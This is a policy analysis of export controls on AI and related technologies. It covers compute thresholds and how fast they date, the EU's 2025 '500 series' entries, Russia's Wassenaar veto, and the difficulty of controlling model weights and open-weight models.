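AI developers replace their models much faster. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, roughly matched a much larger model that the company had released less than five months earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of six in 21 months. If a state had proposed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in February 2025, developers could have reached the same performance with about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the time the entry took effect.

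Slow revision is less of a problem for an entry that describes a function, such as the one for submersibles that choose their own course. An entry for software that selects targets could last for the same reason.

Governments could also shorten the last part of the process. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven changes the Commission made under the dual-use regulation between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated the control list, and each appeared in the Official Journal two to three months after the Commission adopted it. The other removed Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general export authorisations. The Commission adopted it on 3 May 2022, and it appeared the next day. Officials had no technical parameters to check for that change because it concerned a destination.

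### Review dates, expiry and formulas

Legislators can require officials to review a threshold by a certain date. This takes little effort, but officials can miss the date or leave the threshold unchanged. The dual-use regulation gave the Commission power to update the list for five years from 9 September 2021, and required it to report on its use of that power at least nine months before that period ended. The report was therefore due by 9 December 2025, but the Commission issued it on 24 July 2026.

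The regulation also requires a broader evaluation of how the controls work. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invited public comments from 23 July to 15 October 2026. Such an evaluation can show that the system reacts too slowly, but it happens too rarely to keep a compute threshold up to date.

A stronger measure is to let an entry lapse unless officials renew it. The American control on software for analysing geospatial imagery worked this way and ended in January 2023. Expiry forces someone to justify a control again, and it removes old numbers that nobody defends. But Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so one state can already stop the others from adding or changing an entry. If entries expired, that state could also end an existing control by refusing to renew it. Expiry therefore suits national laws better than the Wassenaar lists.

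The opposite default is also possible. The Commission's power to update the list continues for another five years by tacit extension, without a new vote. A threshold that renewed in the same way would survive a deadlock but could stay in force for years after it stopped being useful.

A formula could move the threshold without a new negotiation each time. Suppose the members set a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and agreed to lower it in step with improvements in training methods. They would first have to agree how fast those methods improve. Within the range that fits Ho and colleagues' data, the choice makes a large difference after two years:

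| Assumed halving time | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Kumar and Manning tested a formula that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It needs no estimate of progress, but it does need a reliable figure for the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, for example, would put the threshold between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A single company could also raise the threshold for everyone by training one unusually large model. Officials could deal with the uncertainty by publishing a figure once a year, but unless the members agreed in advance to accept it, each year's figure would need consensus too.

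### Russia's veto and the "500 series"

Russia is one of the 42 members. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The December 2025 plenary still revised entries on lasers, cameras and other equipment, but the changes that the Wassenaar Arrangement named afterwards included none on advanced chips, quantum computers or AI models. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, under a South Korean chair.

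Some governments adopted their own controls on emerging technologies without waiting for international agreement. According to Hogan Lovells, the EU states that did so include France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Their lists differed in language, legal form and coverage, so an exporter with factories in three countries might have had to check three descriptions of the same machine.

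EU law offers a partial remedy. Member states notify the Commission of their national lists, and the Commission publishes them together. As Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains, any other member state can then require a licence for an item on one of those lists. A government can use another state's entry without drafting its own, but it doesn't have to.

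In 2025 the EU added emerging technologies to its control list that the international groups had not agreed on, which it had never done before. On 23 May its member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control items that were not on the Wassenaar list. The Commission put these items into the EU list as a "500 series", named after their entry numbers, and the additions took effect on 15 November.

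The new entries use the familiar drafting methods:

| Entry | Item | How the entry identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Advanced chips | Total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more |
| 3A504.a | Cryogenic cooling systems | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below, for more than 48 hours |
| 3D507 | Software that extracts chip layout data | Function |
| 3E505 | Know-how for making chips with "gate-all-around" transistors | Technique |
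| 4A506 | Quantum computers | Number of quantum bits (qubits) and their error rate |

The entry for quantum computers shows that governments can agree on numbers for a technology that is still immature. It has eight steps, based on the number of working qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. One with 1,100 to 1,999 needs a licence if its error rate is at most 6 in 1,000, and one with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. The drafters covered small, accurate machines and large, less accurate ones in a single table. They also excluded annealing quantum computers, a whole family of designs, by name.

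None of the 500-series entries of 2025 covers AI models. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists every change, and the closest to AI software is the addition of "algorithms" to the examples of technical data in the definition of "technology". This makes it clearer that an algorithm can need a licence, but only if it is required for an item already on the list. The next update, in November 2026, focused on chips, chipmaking equipment and special materials. AEB does not mention AI models in its summary of that update.

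The EU states wrote the 500 series without Russia, so Russia's veto cannot explain why AI models are missing from it. They could have added an entry for model weights but chose hardware instead. The United States then deleted its entry for weights, 4E091, on 19 November 2026, one day before the EU's latest list took effect. A group of like-minded states would therefore need to agree on the purpose of an AI entry before it could negotiate a numerical threshold.

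Britain has acted much as the EU has. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced changes to controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The notice separates these from the changes agreed in the international groups and attributes them to Britain's "wider international commitments". It does not mention AI models.

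Common controls outside Wassenaar can still differ in their details. The EU and the United States both measure chips by TPP, but the main American threshold is 4,800 and the EU's is 6,000. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, so it exceeds the American threshold but not the European one. American rules can still apply to an American chip after it reaches Europe. Buyers look for the most lenient supplier, so such differences matter more as more countries learn to make the item.

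States can agree on a technical parameter even if they use different names for the technology. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and explains in a footnote that an executive order requires the new term. The EU still calls its law the AI Act. The new term does not change any chip's TPP, so officials on both sides can compare their chip entries as easily as before.

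### Files that cross borders unseen

Customs officers can open a crate and look for a machine tool, but a model's weights are a file that its owner can send abroad over the internet. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in about 19 minutes. The much larger Kimi K3 would take a little over six hours at one byte per weight. If the sender encrypts the file, someone watching the connection sees only a large transfer, which could be video or a company's backups.

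Officials can still enforce a licence duty against the companies that hold the weights. Only a few companies train the largest models, and inspectors can examine their contracts, access records and transfer logs. A large company also has a lot to lose from a criminal case. These measures don't stop thieves, who don't apply for licences, so a government worried about theft has to regulate how companies protect their weights.

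The EU list already controls some small pieces of information that unlock a larger item. Entry 3A225 covers certain frequency changers, electrical devices that can drive the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. If a manufacturer locks a powerful frequency changer so that it performs below the threshold, the device can fall outside the entry, but the software or codes that release its full performance need a licence. Drafters could treat AI model weights similarly, letting a company store an encrypted copy in a foreign data centre without a licence but requiring one for the decryption key. The key would be even easier to send secretly than the weights, but the exporter would know exactly which transfer needs a licence.

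A customer in another country can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, and American officials advised for years that using software this way was not an export. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 departed from that advice, but only briefly and for one company.

The November 2026 rule regulates remote access to chips through duties on data centres. If a data centre starts to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company after the centre has bought its chips, its owner needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Operators must also find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

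This approach doesn't require detecting a transfer, because it regulates a building that houses equipment and a business that has a customer list. It still depends on what the operator knows, and a Chinese company could rent chips through a chain of intermediaries. The exemption for recommender systems also requires someone to check what customers do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended its licence requirement to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

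### Open-weight models from outside the regime

The exemption for published information removes open-weight models from control. A company might need a licence to send weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same file on a public website where that customer can download it.

A government could abolish the exemption for weights above some threshold, but this would restrict many researchers who pose no danger. In the United States, it could also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, that the constitution's free-speech clause protects source code. The change would also work only for future models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

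Abolishing the exemption also wouldn't affect developers in countries that don't apply the list. China is not a Wassenaar member, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of strong models, which an army can download if it cannot buy an American model. General AI models therefore do badly on two of Wassenaar's selection criteria, whether an item is available elsewhere and whether its export can be controlled effectively.

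A list could still deny buyers whatever closed models do better than open ones. That gap can be large, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 on browser flaws showed. But denying access helps only until an open model catches up. If that took twelve months, and an entry proposed on the day the closed model came out took 21 months to become law, the entry would take effect nine months after buyers could download an equivalent. States could use national emergency powers within those twelve months, but the normal Wassenaar process would be too slow.

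Open-weight models weaken entries for specialised military software less than entries based on training compute, which mostly cover general models that may soon have open competitors. A foreign army can download a general vision model, but not another army's labelled thermal images of tanks or the model trained on them, as long as their owners keep them private. It would have to collect and label its own images. An entry for targeting software therefore protects something scarce even when the underlying model is freely available.

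China may also restrict some of its own exports. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the Ministry of Commerce is adding 40 products, from AI, biotechnology and solar power, to a list that requires registration before export. Registration would give Chinese officials a record of who sells what, but it doesn't commit China to using the same thresholds as other states or refusing the same customers.

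### Borrowing the method for domestic rules

Most of these obstacles come from the international regime and from trying to control a border. A domestic regulator could avoid both and still write entries with parameters, functions and technical notes. Parliament or an agency could adopt a threshold without Russia's consent and change it when the evidence changed. Such changes can be fairly quick. American officials replaced the connection-speed test in their chip controls a year after introducing it.

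A domestic rule could also impose different duties. It could require a developer to report a model, test it or protect its weights, and these duties could begin before anyone sends or publishes the file and continue after publication. The rule could also apply to businesses that use a model, so a bank that downloaded Kimi K3 to assess loans could have the same duties as one that bought an American model. Inspectors would visit companies inside the country instead of searching for files leaving it.

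For foreign open-weight models, a list entry based on measured abilities would be easier to check than one based on training compute. A regulator can count the weights in a downloaded file but cannot tell from the file how much text the developer trained the model on, so it would have to accept the developer's figure for compute or rely on an outside estimate. To test abilities, the regulator can run the model on its own computers, try to draw out hidden abilities and train it further, without asking the developer for access.

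Domestic rules have limits too. A regulator can fine a bank but has little chance of finding a person who runs a downloaded model at home. If countries chose different thresholds, they would recreate the problem that Hogan Lovells describes with national export lists, and a developer might have to measure the same training run in several ways. Domestic rules also cannot keep a model from a foreign army, so a government with that aim still needs export controls and needs other supplier countries to apply them.
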